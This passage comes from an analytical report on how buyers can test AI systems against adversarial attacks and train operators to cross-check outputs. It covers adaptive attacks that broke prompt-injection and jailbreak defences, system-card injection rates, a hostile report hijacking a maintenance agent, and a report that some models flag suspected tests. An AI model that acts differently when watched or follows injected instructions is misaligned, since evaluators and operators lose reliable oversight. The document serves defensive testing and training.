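The fixed attack is AgentDojo's standard one, which the team ran itself. The median excludes cases where the search never succeeded. PIGuard resisted best, but the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks with it as with no defence.

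The other five defences did no better. MetaSecAlign, a model trained to ignore injected instructions, had a reported attack success rate of 2 per cent, which the search raised to 96 per cent. The team bypassed StruQ and Data Sentinel, two more injection defences, every time. It succeeded 100 per cent of the time against Circuit Breakers and 98 per cent against RPO, both jailbreak defences.

A score of zero against a fixed attack can be almost no evidence that a model is secure. GPT-5 Mini with no added defence scored zero in that test, but the adaptive search succeeded against it in 75 per cent of cases. Spotlighting lowered this to 47 per cent, so the paper's conclusion that such defences add no robustness seems a little too strong. However, the difference could be due to chance, since the search's results varied a lot between runs.

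The attackers had advantages that a vendor might call unrealistic. The search could make 800 tries and, when the team attacked filters, could see the filter's confidence score. A contractor who submits one report a week can do neither. But the search usually needed fewer than 50 tries against Gemini, and the contractor could practise on a copy of the product.

Buyers should also pay for human testers. The team held a contest with more than 500 participants, and at least one person succeeded in each of the 29 cases that both people and the search attempted. The search succeeded in 69 per cent of them. Among contestants who attempted all 29, the best succeeded in 75 per cent, so much of the humans' advantage came from their number.

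Nasr and colleagues left out defences that plan an agent's actions before it reads untrusted text, because in most of the selected cases the attack was certain to fail. This is good evidence for redesigning the system where the task allows it. The maintenance agent can't decide which repair to order before it reads the report. But the company could write ordinary software that permits one order per report, and only for the equipment it sent the contractor to inspect. A hostile report could still lead the agent to order the wrong repair on that equipment, but not to disconnect a breaker elsewhere.

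### Figures in developers' system cards

AI developers publish some of their own test results in *system cards*, documents that accompany new models. In its *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (22 September 2026), Anthropic reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt-injection test in the card. These tests left out the extra safeguards Anthropic uses in its products. Anthropic also warns that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions.

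The July card for Opus 5 supplies numbers for that comparison. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, and that in a Gray Swan test the success rate within 15 tries was 2.0 per cent, down from 5.5 per cent for Opus 4.8. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives rates in the same test of 16.5 per cent for Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. With a single try, the rate for Sol was 3.1 per cent. The comparison is useful because the models faced the same test, but Anthropic chose to publish it.

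Anthropic released two newer models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November. Their card has a section on prompt injection, according to *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), and buyers of either model should read that section instead of relying on figures for Opus.

Figures from different developers' cards usually can't be compared, because the tests differ. OpenAI's April 2026 card for GPT-5.5 covered only *connectors*, which link a model to outside services, and used attacks that OpenAI already knew. It reported a robustness score, where higher is better, while Anthropic reports attack success rates. VentureBeat, which compared the two companies' cards, also reports that attacks on Opus 4.8 as a browser agent succeeded in 31.5 per cent of attempts without safeguards and 0.5 per cent with them, so a buyer could make the model look terrible or excellent by choosing one figure.

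The number of tries matters just as much. When Opus 4.6 operated a computer screen without safeguards, a single attack succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time, but VentureBeat reports that the success rate reached 78.6 per cent by the 200th try. With safeguards, the rate by the 200th try was still 57.1 per cent.

Even two Gray Swan results for the same model can differ widely. In the public contest, attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 0.5 per cent of the time. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a Gray Swan benchmark in which a single very strong attack succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time, rising to 63 per cent with 100 attempts. The contest's rate was bound to be lower because it counted every participant's failed experiments and usually required the attack to stay hidden, while the benchmark used selected strong attacks.

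### What to test in the buyer's own installation

No system card covers the power company's work-order database, its instructions to the agent, or the permissions it has granted. The company has to test these itself, with the settings it will use in service. One such setting is "thinking", the reasoning that some models write before they answer, and its effect is hard to predict. In the rerun, the contest attacks succeeded against Kimi K2 less often with thinking on (30 per cent) than off (35 per cent). For the Opus 4.8 browser agent with safeguards, the success rate was 0.5 per cent with thinking on and zero with it off.

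The company should also ask whether the safeguards described in a card apply when its own software calls the model, and which model will answer. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that when Fable 5.2 blocks a high-risk cybersecurity request, Anthropic serves an answer from the older Opus 4.8. A maintenance report that discusses a penetration test might trigger this switch, so testers should include some such reports and record which model handled each case.

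Test reports should look like real ones, with the company's usual forms, abbreviations and spelling mistakes. According to Help Net Security, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 were more likely than Anthropic's other recent models to mention a suspected test in their output, which Anthropic says makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. If an agent resists an attack only in reports that look artificial, the test will overstate its robustness. Testers can check for this by putting the same attacks into copies of old reports and comparing the results.

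## What operators are taught and how the training is built

A thorough acceptance test gives the buyer a collection of attacks that worked. The vendor may be unable to fix all the weaknesses behind them, so operators have to catch some of the system's errors. Training can show them what an attack looks like, but many attacks have no visible signs, so operators also need to learn other ways to check the system's output.

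### Visible traces in the input

Some signs of an attack are visible in the input itself. A printed patch is a block of garish pattern on a coat or a board, and a silicone mask may show an edge at the neck. Phishing pages built to get past a detector often have a cropped or blurred logo. A supervisor who reads a contractor's whole report can find a hostile instruction in it, unless the attacker has hidden it, for example in white text on a white page.

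Other attacks have no visible signs that something is wrong. People generally can't spot faint changes spread over every pixel of a picture. A false sensor reading of 2.00 metres looks exactly like a true one, and good recorded video injected into a face check may look like a live customer. A backdoor's trigger could be an ordinary hat.

Trainers should also show operators harmless oddities, because these are common. Suppose 500 people a day pass a factory gate and one in 50 wears a loud pattern. A guard trained to report every loud pattern will make ten reports a day, and colleagues will soon stop reading them.

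### Odd behaviour by the system

A printed pattern rarely works from every angle, so a camera may detect a person, lose them and detect them again as they walk. A hijacked agent may open a work order that nobody requested. An attacker probing a spam filter from outside may send hundreds of messages that differ by a word or two.

These signs appear in different places, so different staff need to learn different ones. A guard can see a detection box flicker on a screen, but only the security team or the vendor is likely to see the log of repeated queries.

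An attacker who has practised on their own copy of the product leaves no record of probing in the buyer's log. Others can spread their queries over many accounts and several weeks to avoid notice. The poisoned model on the uncrewed boat Bauza behaved normally until its trigger came into view. When an intruder gets past a perimeter camera, the guard may see nothing unusual.

A sudden change can also have harmless causes, such as a software update or the first snow of the year. Operators should be told when the vendor changes the model, or they will waste time investigating the update.

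### Disagreement with other evidence

Whatever method the attacker used, a wrong output may conflict with something else the operator knows. For example, a fence sensor may go off while the camera reports an empty strip, or a contractor may say on the phone that a breaker is healthy when the agent recommends disconnecting it.

Elie Alhajjar (2022), then a researcher at the US Military Academy, claims in *Adversarial Machine Learning: A Threat to NATO Missions* that people teamed with AI can recognise an adversarial attack and guide the system to behave properly. He gives no evidence, but one of his examples suggests when this might be true. Small pixel changes can make a classifier label a school bus as an ostrich. Anyone who sees the picture beside the label will spot the mistake, even though they can't see the altered pixels. Operators therefore need a screen that shows the input as well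 as the answer, because they can't spot the mistake from the word "ostrich" alone.

The comparison works only if the attacker can't control both sources. Two cameras that run the same model may miss the same patterned board. If two level gauges report through one controller, an attacker who has taken over that controller can falsify both. If an attacker falsifies every reading consistently, the operator has to leave the screen to find a disagreement.

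### What official guidance asks for

The joint guidance from CISA and ASD's ACSC has the most practical advice for a control room. It recommends teaching staff the basics of AI and threat modelling so that they can interpret a system's outputs and check them against other sensor readings, such as vibration, temperature or voltage, and against their own senses. For example, an engineer who doubts a model's assessment that a pump is healthy can go and listen to the pump. The agencies also want staff to know what to do if an output is invalid, and they recommend clear written procedures for operations and incidents.

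This training teaches people to verify outputs more than to recognise attacks. The agencies tell companies to plan for malicious activity against AI systems, but they don't describe what it would look like to an operator. Verification seems the right priority for a control room, because an operator who checks the real tank will find a false level reading whether it came from an attacker, a drifting meter or a software fault.

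If a model produces 200 outputs a day and each check takes two minutes, checking them all takes six hours and 40 minutes. So the company has to choose which outputs to check, perhaps those that would start, stop or disconnect equipment.

The agencies also worry that staff who rely on AI will forget how to run the plant without it. They want every AI-enabled process to be able to return to conventional automation or manual control, and the plant's safety and incident procedures to explain how to bypass or replace the AI. They urge particular caution where AI controls equipment directly, because a problem can grow before operators notice it. An operator who last ran the pumps by hand five years ago may not manage it during an attack, so operators need to practice the fallback too.

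Their advice on explanations is less useful against an attacker. They suggest that operators ask for a clear account of how the AI system reached its outputs, but admit it is an open question whether the available tools are good enough for operational technology. An explanation based on false readings can be coherent, so operators shouldn't count it as independent evidence.

The EU's AI Act will make some preparation compulsory. Article 14 requires providers to design each high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, notice anomalies, override its output and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Authority matters because a guard who spots an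 attack can't do much about it without permission to override the camera. Neither article requires training on adversarial inputs or sets a syllabus or test.

Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as picking a wanted person out of a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions for police and border work. This should catch some false matches, but it doesn't help when the system fails to match an attacker, and two people who examine the same doctored picture may make the same mistake.

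The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) requires the military services to certify that operators have been trained in a weapon's capabilities and the tactics for using it. The services must also review the training periodically to make sure operators and commanders understand the system's limits in realistic conditions, "including as a result of possible adversary actions". The directive's definition of failure covers jamming, spoofing and decoys.

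Before the US Defense Department fields most kinds of new autonomous weapon, three senior officials must verify that adequate training exists and that operators and commanders use it, according to the directive summarized in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive this check in cases of urgent military need. The directive doesn't specify which attacks the training must include or what score an operator must reach.

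The directive also excludes systems that aren't weapons, so its training requirements may not cover an analyst whose software only suggests targets. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that software that combines sensor feeds and selects targets should count as a weapon system in its own right. That would presumably bring the analyst's training under the directive. CSIS also reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. Anyone who copies these clauses into a contract should check for a newer version first.

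### Briefings and simulator drills

A briefing is the easiest way to teach attack signatures, and the acceptance test supplies the material. The trainer can show frames in which a disguise got past the camera, next to frames of the same person without it. Some examples should contain no visible trace of the attack, so that trainees learn that a normal-looking picture doesn't rule one out. The trainer should hold a few attacks back for a later exercise, because people may learn to recognise ten particular boards instead of checking the fence sensor.

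Anyone with a slide deck of working attacks could use it to defeat the product, and a corrupt guard could sell it. The company can reduce this risk by showing most staff only attacks that the vendor has since fixed, and showing attacks that still work only to the few people who investigate alarms.

In a simulator drill, trainees see the attack on a copy of their normal screen and must respond. This is much closer to the job, because nobody tells them that the next picture contains something odd. To simulate the camera, the trainer can play recorded footage through the vendor's software, but a plant needs a simulator that responds to what the trainee does.

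Neither method includes an attack on a learned model unless the trainer adds one. A plant simulator that shows only burst pipes and failed pumps gives good practice in manual control, but the trainee never has to doubt the model.

### Table-top and live exercises

In a table-top exercise, participants talk through an incident as an organiser reveals it. CISA held one about AI in June 2024 through its partnership with industry, the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative. Participants included IBM's X-Force security team and HiddenLayer. HiddenLayer's chief executive called simulated attacks on AI "an invaluable training ground" for security teams, but the company sells protection for AI systems and so has a commercial interest in that view.

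This exercise does cover cyber incidents that involve an AI system. WaterISAC's *AI Preparedness/Resilience*, a notice from the US water sector's information-sharing body, describes one of the exercise's aims as assessing how government, industry and foreign partners share information about such incidents. CISA also used the lessons to write a playbook for them, and published the three-module scenario, which a water company could adapt for an afternoon's discussion with its managers.

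A discussion exercise can reveal that nobody knows whom to call at the vendor or who may switch the model off. It gives a control-room operator no practice in noticing a false reading, because the organiser announces that something has gone wrong.

Live exercises put defenders on working equipment while a red team attacks it. NATO's cyber defence centre in Tallinn runs one of the best known, Locked Shields, every year. According to Computer Weekly's *Sans Institute preps live systems for Nato cyber exercise*, the training body SANS prepared a working power-generation system for 16 teams to defend in the 2026 exercise, with close to 70 physical control devices and 100 virtual machines. A wrong decision can throttle a turbine or open a breaker while the team watches. The teams must stop the intruders, keep the power on, and remain able to monitor and control the equipment.

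That is excellent practice for the fallback. But the attacks in Computer Weekly's account are on networks and industrial controls, and AI comes up only as something attackers might use. A utility that sends a team to such an exercise shouldn't assume the team has learned to handle a fooled model. It could ask the organisers to add a model for the red team to try to fool, such as an anomaly detector.

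### False threats in baggage X-rays

Airports can train X-ray screeners during ordinary work with *threat image projection*, software that adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. If the screener raises the alarm, the software displays a message saying that the threat was artificial, and if the screener misses it, the software reports the miss. Supervisors get a record of how each screener performs.

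The method gives screeners practice at finding bombs and lets their employer check whether they can. Real bombs are so rare that a screener could work for decades without seeing one.

Monthly scores still need careful reading because they can rest on only a few threats. Suppose a screener finds 13 of 17 artificial threats in a month, or 76 per cent. Even if the threats are equally hard, the screener's true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 50 to 93 per cent. An employer who disciplined the lowest scorer each month would often be punishing someone for bad luck.

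Threat image projection tests whether a person can find a prohibited item. It doesn't normally include attacks on a learned component, but a buyer could adapt it. The power company could occasionally show its guards recorded footage of an intruder whom the camera's model missed, with no detection box and no alarm. Guards could catch the intruder only by looking at the picture or checking the fence sensor, so a fair test would also have to simulate the sensor's signal.

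The adaptation has some dangers. The inserted footage could hide a real intruder, so the system should show it briefly and return to the live picture at once if another sensor goes off. Guards who see a drill every week may assume that a real intrusion is another drill, so they should always respond until a message tells them to stop. In a plant, false readings for training must reach only the operator's display, because they could cause a real accident if they reached the controller.

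### A drill for a water plant

The tank from the earlier example has a base of 10 square metres and a metre to spare. Water enters at 100 cubic metres an hour and leaves at 60, so the level rises by 6.7 centimetres a minute. This time the attacker controls both the level and inflow readings, and holds the level reading at 2.00 metres and the inflow reading at 60 cubic metres an hour. A steady level is consistent with equal inflow and outflow, so the anomaly detector reports normal operation.

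The *cue* is the pump's power use, which the detector's designer left out and the attacker can't access. In this invented plant, the pump draws 20 kilowatts at 100 cubic metres an hour and 14 at 60. The screen shows a flow of 60 but a power draw of 20 kilowatts, which matches a flow of 100. The level line is also suspicious because it is flat, while a real reading varies by a few millimetres, though a more careful attacker would add that variation.

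The *cross-check* is a sight glass, a clear tube on the side of the tank that shows the water level without any electronics. In the drill, the trainee radios a technician, played by the trainer, who takes four minutes to walk there and then reads out the true level from the simulator. A good run looks like this:

| Minute | True level | Level on screen | What the trainee does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 m | 2.00 m | Nothing yet, as the false readings have only just begun |
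| 4 | 2.27 m | 2.00 m | Sees that the pump power doesn't fit the flow, and radios the technician |
| 8 | 2.53 m | 2.00 m | Hears the sight-glass reading and declares the screen readings invalid |
| 9 | 2.60 m | 2.00 m | Takes the pump out of automatic control and cuts the inflow |
| 15 | 3.00 m | 2.00 m | Would see the tank overflow if nobody had acted |

The *decision* at minute 8 is to stop trusting the level reading, the inflow reading and the detector's "normal" result. The company should settle in advance how large a disagreement justifies this decision and who may make it.

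In the *fallback*, a trainee who simply stops the pump prevents the flood, but water still leaves the tank at 60 cubic metres an hour. The tank holds 26 cubic metres and will be empty in 26 minutes. The trainee has to reduce the inflow to match the outflow, without a flow meter to rely on, by having the technician adjust the valve until the level in the sight glass stops moving. A trainee who has only read the procedure may not think of this in time.

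Only some of the training runs should contain an attack. Out of 12, four might contain an attack, four an ordinary fault such as a drifting meter, and four nothing unusual. If every run contained an attack, trainees could get a perfect score by going straight to manual control each time. The first steps are the same for a fault and an attack, because the operator has to make the plant safe before anyone knows the cause. In an attack, the operator should also call the security team, preserve the logs, and distrust other readings that pass through the same equipment.

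For each run, the trainer records:

- **Time to notice:** the minutes from the first false reading to the trainee's first question or check.
- **Correct action:** whether the trainee checked the sight glass, controlled the inflow and kept the water supply going, and how long each step took.
- **False alarms:** how often the trainee switched to manual control when nothing was wrong.
- **Effect on the plant:** the highest and lowest true water levels during the run.

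Average detection times can mislead when some trainees never notice the attack. Suppose four trainees notice it after 3, 4, 6 and 9 minutes, and a fifth never does, so that run ends in an overflow. The average for the four who noticed is 5.5 minutes, which leaves out the failed run. It is better to report the median for all five, which is 6 minutes, along with the overflow.

The times also show how much delay the plant can tolerate. The walk takes 4 minutes, and the decision and the switch together take 1, so the trainee has to notice the problem by minute 10. If the walk took 8 minutes, the deadline would be minute 6, and the person who needed 9 minutes to notice would be too late to prevent the flood. In that case, moving a camera to the sight glass might help more than another day of training.

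A drill can fail even when the trainee spots the attack. FedScoop's *Can government and industry prove they’re ready for a cyberattack?*, an opinion piece by an executive at the security firm AttackIQ, describes an exercise in which an analyst detects stolen credentials but doesn't know who can approve disabling the account. It recommends agreeing beforehand on what counts as success, since one team may count an alert and another may require containment. Each delay should lead to a specific correction with a named person responsible, and a later exercise should test the correction. The article promotes the kind of testing AttackIQ sells, but this advice costs little to follow. At the water plant, if the trainer found that the operator waited three minutes for a supervisor's permission, the company could give the operator standing permission.

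The drill may also reveal a cheaper remedy than training. Once the company sees that pump power reveals the attack, it can add that measurement to the detector. In the next round, the trainer can let the attacker falsify the pump power too. The operator's screen then shows no sign of the attack except perhaps the flat line, and someone would have to check the sight glass every ten minutes to catch the attack in time, which few plants would pay for. A mechanical float switch that stops the pump when the water gets too high would prevent the flood even if no one noticed the attack. The operator would then have to restore the supply before the tank ran dry.

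## Whether trained people recognise attacks

The trainee in the water-plant drill had a contradiction on the screen to go on. Some writers expect people to notice attacks more easily than that, because inputs that fool a model often don't fool a person. David Danks, then a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, calls human performance "strongly robust to adversarial attacks against AIs" in an essay for IEEE Spectrum. People don't mistake a turtle for a rifle because of noise in the picture, and a driver who sees tape on a stop sign still stops. Danks hopes that people will recognise an attack and correct the system, as does Alhajjar, whose example is a school bus labelled as an ostrich.

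This works only if someone sees the input as well as the machine's answer. Danks accepts that limit, noting that surveillance software may process far more data than people can view, and that a sensor may transmit its conclusions without the original image.

His examples also leave the content of the picture intact, so the turtle still looks like a turtle. An attacker who can edit the picture convincingly can also change what a person sees in it.

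### Radiologists and altered mammograms

Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021) tested this harder case in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*. They expected radiologists to catch simpler attacks fairly easily. A patch is often obvious, and faint noise produces a diagnosis that doesn't match the picture. An entirely fake image may conflict with the patient's earlier scans.

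The team trained a model to detect breast cancer, using mammograms from 1,284 women. They also trained image generators to add cancerous tissue to healthy images and remove it from others. The model classified 363 of 438 test images correctly. When the team altered those 363, the model reversed its diagnosis on 251 (69.1 per cent). Removing cancerous tissue changed the diagnosis in 42 of 44 images, and adding it did so in 209 of 319.

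In a sense the model often classified the altered image correctly, because the alteration had actually removed or added signs of cancer. A radiologist looking at the same image could easily make the same mistake.

Five breast-imaging specialists looked at 436 mammograms, half of them fake, and marked each as real, fake or unsure. They then trained by studying 100 sets of three images: an original, its fake version, and an image showing the difference between the two. Nobody explained the differences or answered questions. Afterwards they judged 440 new images, again half of them fake.

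| Radiologist's experience | Fakes identified before training | Fakes identified after | Real images recognised before training | Real images recognised after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 years | 29% | 30% | 94% | 85% |
| 13 years | 51% | 65% | 65% | 49% |
| 12 years | 35% | 51% | 100% | 97% |
| 7 years | 71% | 70% | 94% | 95% |
| Under 1 year | 44% | 27% | 61% | 65% |

After training, the two most experienced radiologists were significantly worse at recognising real images. One of them was no better at recognising fakes. The other found more fakes, but mainly because she had become more suspicious of all images. The share of fakes she called fake rose from 51 to 65 per cent, while the share of real images she called fake rose from 35 to 51 per cent, so the gap between the two shrank from 16 points to 14.

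Only the radiologist with 12 years' experience clearly improved. The least experienced one did worse than guessing after the training, since she labelled about a third of the real images as fake but only 27 per cent of the fake ones. Time spent looking didn't predict success, and the best reader was the fastest in the test before training, at about seven seconds an image.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that training "showed promise", which seems generous. Averaged over the five readers, detection of fakes rose from 46 to 49 per cent, recognition of real images fell from 83 to 78 per cent, and overall accuracy stayed at 64 per cent. The study had no untrained comparison group, so some of the changes could come from tiredness or from a different set of images.

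The readers spent only 19 to 32 minutes on the course, though, and a teacher who explained what to look for might have achieved more. The quality of the fakes also mattered. Before training, the most experienced radiologist identified 61 per cent of the fakes at a lower resolution, about twice her rate at the higher resolution.

### Lung scans with and without a warning

The mammogram readers knew that some images might be fake, whereas a radiologist at work is looking for cancer rather than tampering. Mirsky and colleagues (2019), in *CT-GAN*, tested three radiologists in both situations, using software that added tumours to lung CT scans or removed them.

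In the first trial, the radiologists diagnosed 80 scans without knowing that the team had altered 60 of them. Added tumours led to a false diagnosis 99.2 per cent of the time, and removed tumours did so 95.8 per cent of the time. These averages include a prize-winning cancer-detection model, which diagnosed cancer in all 30 scans with added tumours. Only one radiologist reported anything abnormal about the images, which was some noise near one of the removals.

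The paper suggests *inattentional blindness* as an explanation. People concentrating on one task can miss something obvious but unrelated to it. A radiologist searching for large nodules may look straight at a badly blended edge and not notice it.

The team then told the radiologists about the attack and asked them to find the fakes in 20 more scans. The attack's success rate fell to 70 per cent for added tumours but only to 90 per cent for removed ones, a change the team did not consider significant. Even that small drop may not be real, because the paper's table shows that the three unwarned radiologists had already missed the cancer in 81 of 90 readings of scans with tumours removed, which is also 90 per cent.

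A warning therefore seems to help with some attacks, and it takes almost no effort to give. But each warned radiologist saw only five scans with tumours added and five with tumours removed, so the figures are rough. The radiologists also raised many false alarms and had little confidence in their answers. Mirsky and colleagues suspect that a doctor in that position might not report a possible attack.

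Cruder fakes were much easier to spot. When the team simply pasted tumours into ten scans, one of the radiologists identified all ten, but also called three of ten genuine cancers fake. The team prefers to detect tampering with digital signatures. The scanner signs each image, and the viewing software checks the signature. This check reveals tampering, however realistic the result, as long as it happens after the scanner signs the image.

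### Training people to spot morphed passport photographs

Two experiments on morphed passport photographs, which blend two people's faces, produced opposite results about training. In *Detecting morphed passport photos* (2018), Robertson, Mungall and colleagues showed 80 volunteers sets of ten photographs, half of them morphs. Everyone then received tips, such as looking for the ghostly outline of a second face or of someone else's hair across the forehead. Half the volunteers also practised on 20 pairs of photographs and learned the right answer after each pair.

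Volunteers given only tips improved their detection of morphs from 50 to 71 per cent, while those who also practised improved from 45 to 79 per cent. False alarms fell to 7 per cent in both groups, from 23 and 27 per cent, so the volunteers had learned to tell the photographs apart and weren't just more suspicious.

Kramer, Mireku and colleagues (2019), in *Face morphing attacks*, repeated the experiment with better morphs. They used photo-editing software to remove the ghostly outlines, as a careful criminal would, and changed the training tips to match, telling volunteers to look for unusually smooth skin and irregular hair. Training made no measurable difference. During practice, volunteers picked the morph out of a pair 51 per cent of the time, which is no better than chance, compared with 89 per cent in the earlier experiment.

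In a second experiment, volunteers who had seen the tips got 57 per cent of photographs right, compared with 54 per cent for those who hadn't. With only 20 people in each group, the difference could be due to chance. The training in the earlier experiment seems to have taught people the flaws in one batch of fakes, and an attacker who knows what guards look for can remove those flaws.

Kramer and colleagues also tested their morphs face to face. Students approached strangers on a university campus, showed them a passport-sized photograph and asked, "Is the image a photo of me?" The strangers said yes to 83 per cent of the genuine photographs, 49 per cent of the morphs and 16 per cent of the photographs of someone else. When asked whether they had any reason to reject the photograph as identification, only 15 of the 470 people who saw a morph mentioned anything like computer manipulation.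 After reading the tips, people correctly identified 64 per cent of the morphs, but they also mistook 36 per cent of the genuine photographs for morphs.

Godage, Løvåsdal and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Human Observer Ability in Morphing Attack Detection*, tested a group made up mostly of people who check passports for a living, including border guards, passport officers and document examiners from more than 40 countries. When 469 of them could compare the suspect photograph with a trusted one from a border gate, their accuracy averaged 64 per cent. Without the trusted photograph, 410 of them averaged 59 per cent, where guessing would give 50.

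Individual scores with the trusted photograph ranged from 20 to 99.5 per cent. Specialists in comparing faces had the highest group score, 73 per cent, and 12 of the 44 scored above 90. An employer might therefore gain more by identifying people who are good at the task than by sending everyone on the same course.

The length of a person's training in comparing faces made no clear difference to how well they detected morphs. With a trusted photograph available, people with no such training averaged 62.8 per cent, and people with more than five years of it averaged 62.5 per cent. But this training was general, and Godage and colleagues knew of no comprehensive course on morphs, so their results don't show that a good one would fail.

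Some evidence suggests that deep familiarity with morphing helps people recognise it. Godage and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Zhang and colleagues (not the RAND team) in which 14 people who knew morphing extremely well reached 97 per cent accuracy on single photographs, compared with 79 per cent for inexperienced viewers. However, the group was very small, and a buyer can't count on having such people at every desk.

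Godage and colleagues tried four automatic detectors, which generally beat the human observers. Such software has kept improving, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection*.

### One attack in 10,000

In most of these experiments, about half the images were fake or altered, but an operator at work will see far fewer. *Psychophysical Evaluation of Human Performance in Detecting Digital Face Image Manipulations* (2022) notes that researchers assume such attacks are rare compared with legitimate border crossings. The *base rate*, the share of inputs that are attacks, affects how likely an alarm is to be a real attack.

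Suppose one input in 10,000 is an attack. A trained operator reports 70 per cent of attacks and wrongly reports 5 per cent of harmless inputs, which is close to what the best mammogram reader achieved. For every 10,000 inputs, the operator can expect

attacks reported = 1 × 0.70 = 0.7

false alarms = 9,999 × 0.05 ≈ 500

false alarms for each attack reported = 500 / 0.7 ≈ 714

Only about one alarm in 700 is real. Teaching the operator to catch every attack would barely help, because there would still be 500 false alarms for each real one. Cutting the false alarm rate from 5 to 0.5 per cent instead would reduce this to about 71 false alarms for each real one.

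Zhou and colleagues defend their training partly by arguing that false alarms on real mammograms are tolerable, since they may add little work. Whether they are tolerable depends on the base rate of altered scans and on what happens after an alarm. A hospital might accept 500 automatic signature checks to find one altered scan, but it is unlikely to accept 500 repeat examinations, which patients would also object to.

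Nobody knows the true base rate for morphs. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) MORPH 4B* (Ngan and Grother, 2025), NIST's advice on using morph detectors in operations, says that the rate is hard to measure without the detectors themselves. For agencies that believe the risk is low, Ngan and Grother suggest setting the software to produce no more false alarms than staff can investigate. For example, an office that receives 5,000 applications a day and can investigate 25 would need a false alarm rate of at most 0.5 per cent.

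Ngan and Grother acknowledge that a stricter setting misses more morphs. Where fraud is more likely, they suggest accepting more false alarms and arranging a cheap way to deal with them. An agency that enrols people online could ask anyone whose photograph the software flags to come to an office instead.

### Rare attacks and trusted machines

People tend to miss a target more often when it is rare, even if they could find it easily in a test where it was common. This is partly because baggage screeners who have seen 5,000 harmless bags stop searching sooner and need stronger evidence before raising an alarm. That is a sensible response to hundreds of false alarms, but it also lets more attacks through.

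A simple model shows how large the effect could be. Assume that every input gives the operator some feeling of suspicion, that the feeling varies along a bell curve, and that the curve for attacks is the same shape but further to the right. The operator reports anything above a certain level. An operator who starts with 70 per cent detection and 5 per cent false alarms, then raises that level, would get these results:

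| Harmless inputs reported | Attacks reported | False alarms for each attack reported |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 70% | 714 |
| 1% | 44% | 228 |
| 0.1% | 18% | 56 |

The operator's eyesight and knowledge are the same in every row. A buyer who finds that operators detect 70 per cent of fakes in a test set that is half fake could be badly wrong to assume the same rate in service. The false threats that airports project into X-ray images partly remedy this by making targets less rare.

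Over-reliance on automation adds to the problem. If a camera's model is wrong once in 10,000 outputs and each check takes two minutes, an operator would spend about 333 hours on checks for every error found. After a few weeks without finding an error, most people will check less carefully or stop. They may then miss an intruder because the camera raised no alarm, or follow wrong advice even though the evidence against it is on the same screen.

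An attack can also make a model confirm a person's mistake. In the CT study, a radiologist who was unsure about an added tumour and used the cancer-detection model as a check would have seen it classified as cancer.

The experiments on mammograms, CT scans and morphs did not measure this effect, because the participants judged the images without seeing an AI's answer. The results may therefore overstate how often operators who rely on such an answer would notice an attack. They could also understate how often operators would notice attacks like the turtle, where the machine's absurd answer is the clue. Zhou and colleagues leave it to later work to measure how altered images affect radiologists' own diagnoses. The most useful experiment for a buyer would attack the AI aid while operators do their normal work, with few attacks and no warning.

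### A comparison from outside machine learning: phishing

Companies have trained staff to recognise phishing e-mails for years, so there is much better evidence about whether this training works in ordinary jobs. Phishing attackers try to fool a person, not a model. Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, analysed an eight-month trial with more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large American hospital group.

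An employer sent its employees ten kinds of fake phishing message. Those who clicked on the link saw a training page, or an ordinary error message if they were in a randomly chosen control group. Training reduced the average failure rate by only 2 per cent. Employees who had recently completed the compulsory annual security course did no better than those who had taken it longer ago.

The choice of message mattered much more than the training. Some messages fooled 1 or 2 per cent of recipients and others more than 30 per cent. A company that sent a difficult message in January and an easy one in June could report a large improvement even if its staff had learned nothing. Ho and colleagues therefore insist on an untrained control group.

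The study also found that most people didn't do the training, which helps explain the poor results. More than half the sessions on the training page ended within ten seconds, and employees completed fewer than 24 per cent of them. Those who finished an interactive lesson were 19 per cent less likely to click on a later message. This could mean that the lesson works, or that careful people are more likely to finish lessons.

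Earlier studies cited by Ho and colleagues suggest that the benefit of security training disappears within one to five months. In a study by Lain and colleagues, training helped no more than an e-mail warning people that they would face consequences if they failed again. Much of the benefit of training may therefore come from the reminder.

Control-room operators may learn more than these employees did, since a company can give a dozen operators a day in a simulator and watch them finish it. But a false sensor reading may give an operator no sign that anything is wrong, whereas a phishing message contains clues that the reader can notice.

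### Training people to respond and cross-check

The best argument for training is that operators can respond well to an attack without recognising it. Another comparison from outside machine learning supports this. In *A View from the Cockpit*, Smith, Strohmeier and colleagues (2020) studied how 30 pilots qualified on the Airbus A320 reacted in a flight simulator to attacks on the aircraft's radio systems. The description of their conference talk mentions false collision warnings and landing guidance that leads to the wrong end of the runway.

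In the landing attack, a false radio signal moved the apparent touchdown point about two kilometres. Twenty-six of the 30 pilots broke off the approach to try again. The other four landed because they had a good view of the runway. Pilots already train to abandon an approach that looks wrong and to compare their instruments with what they can see, and neither response requires them to know that they are under attack.

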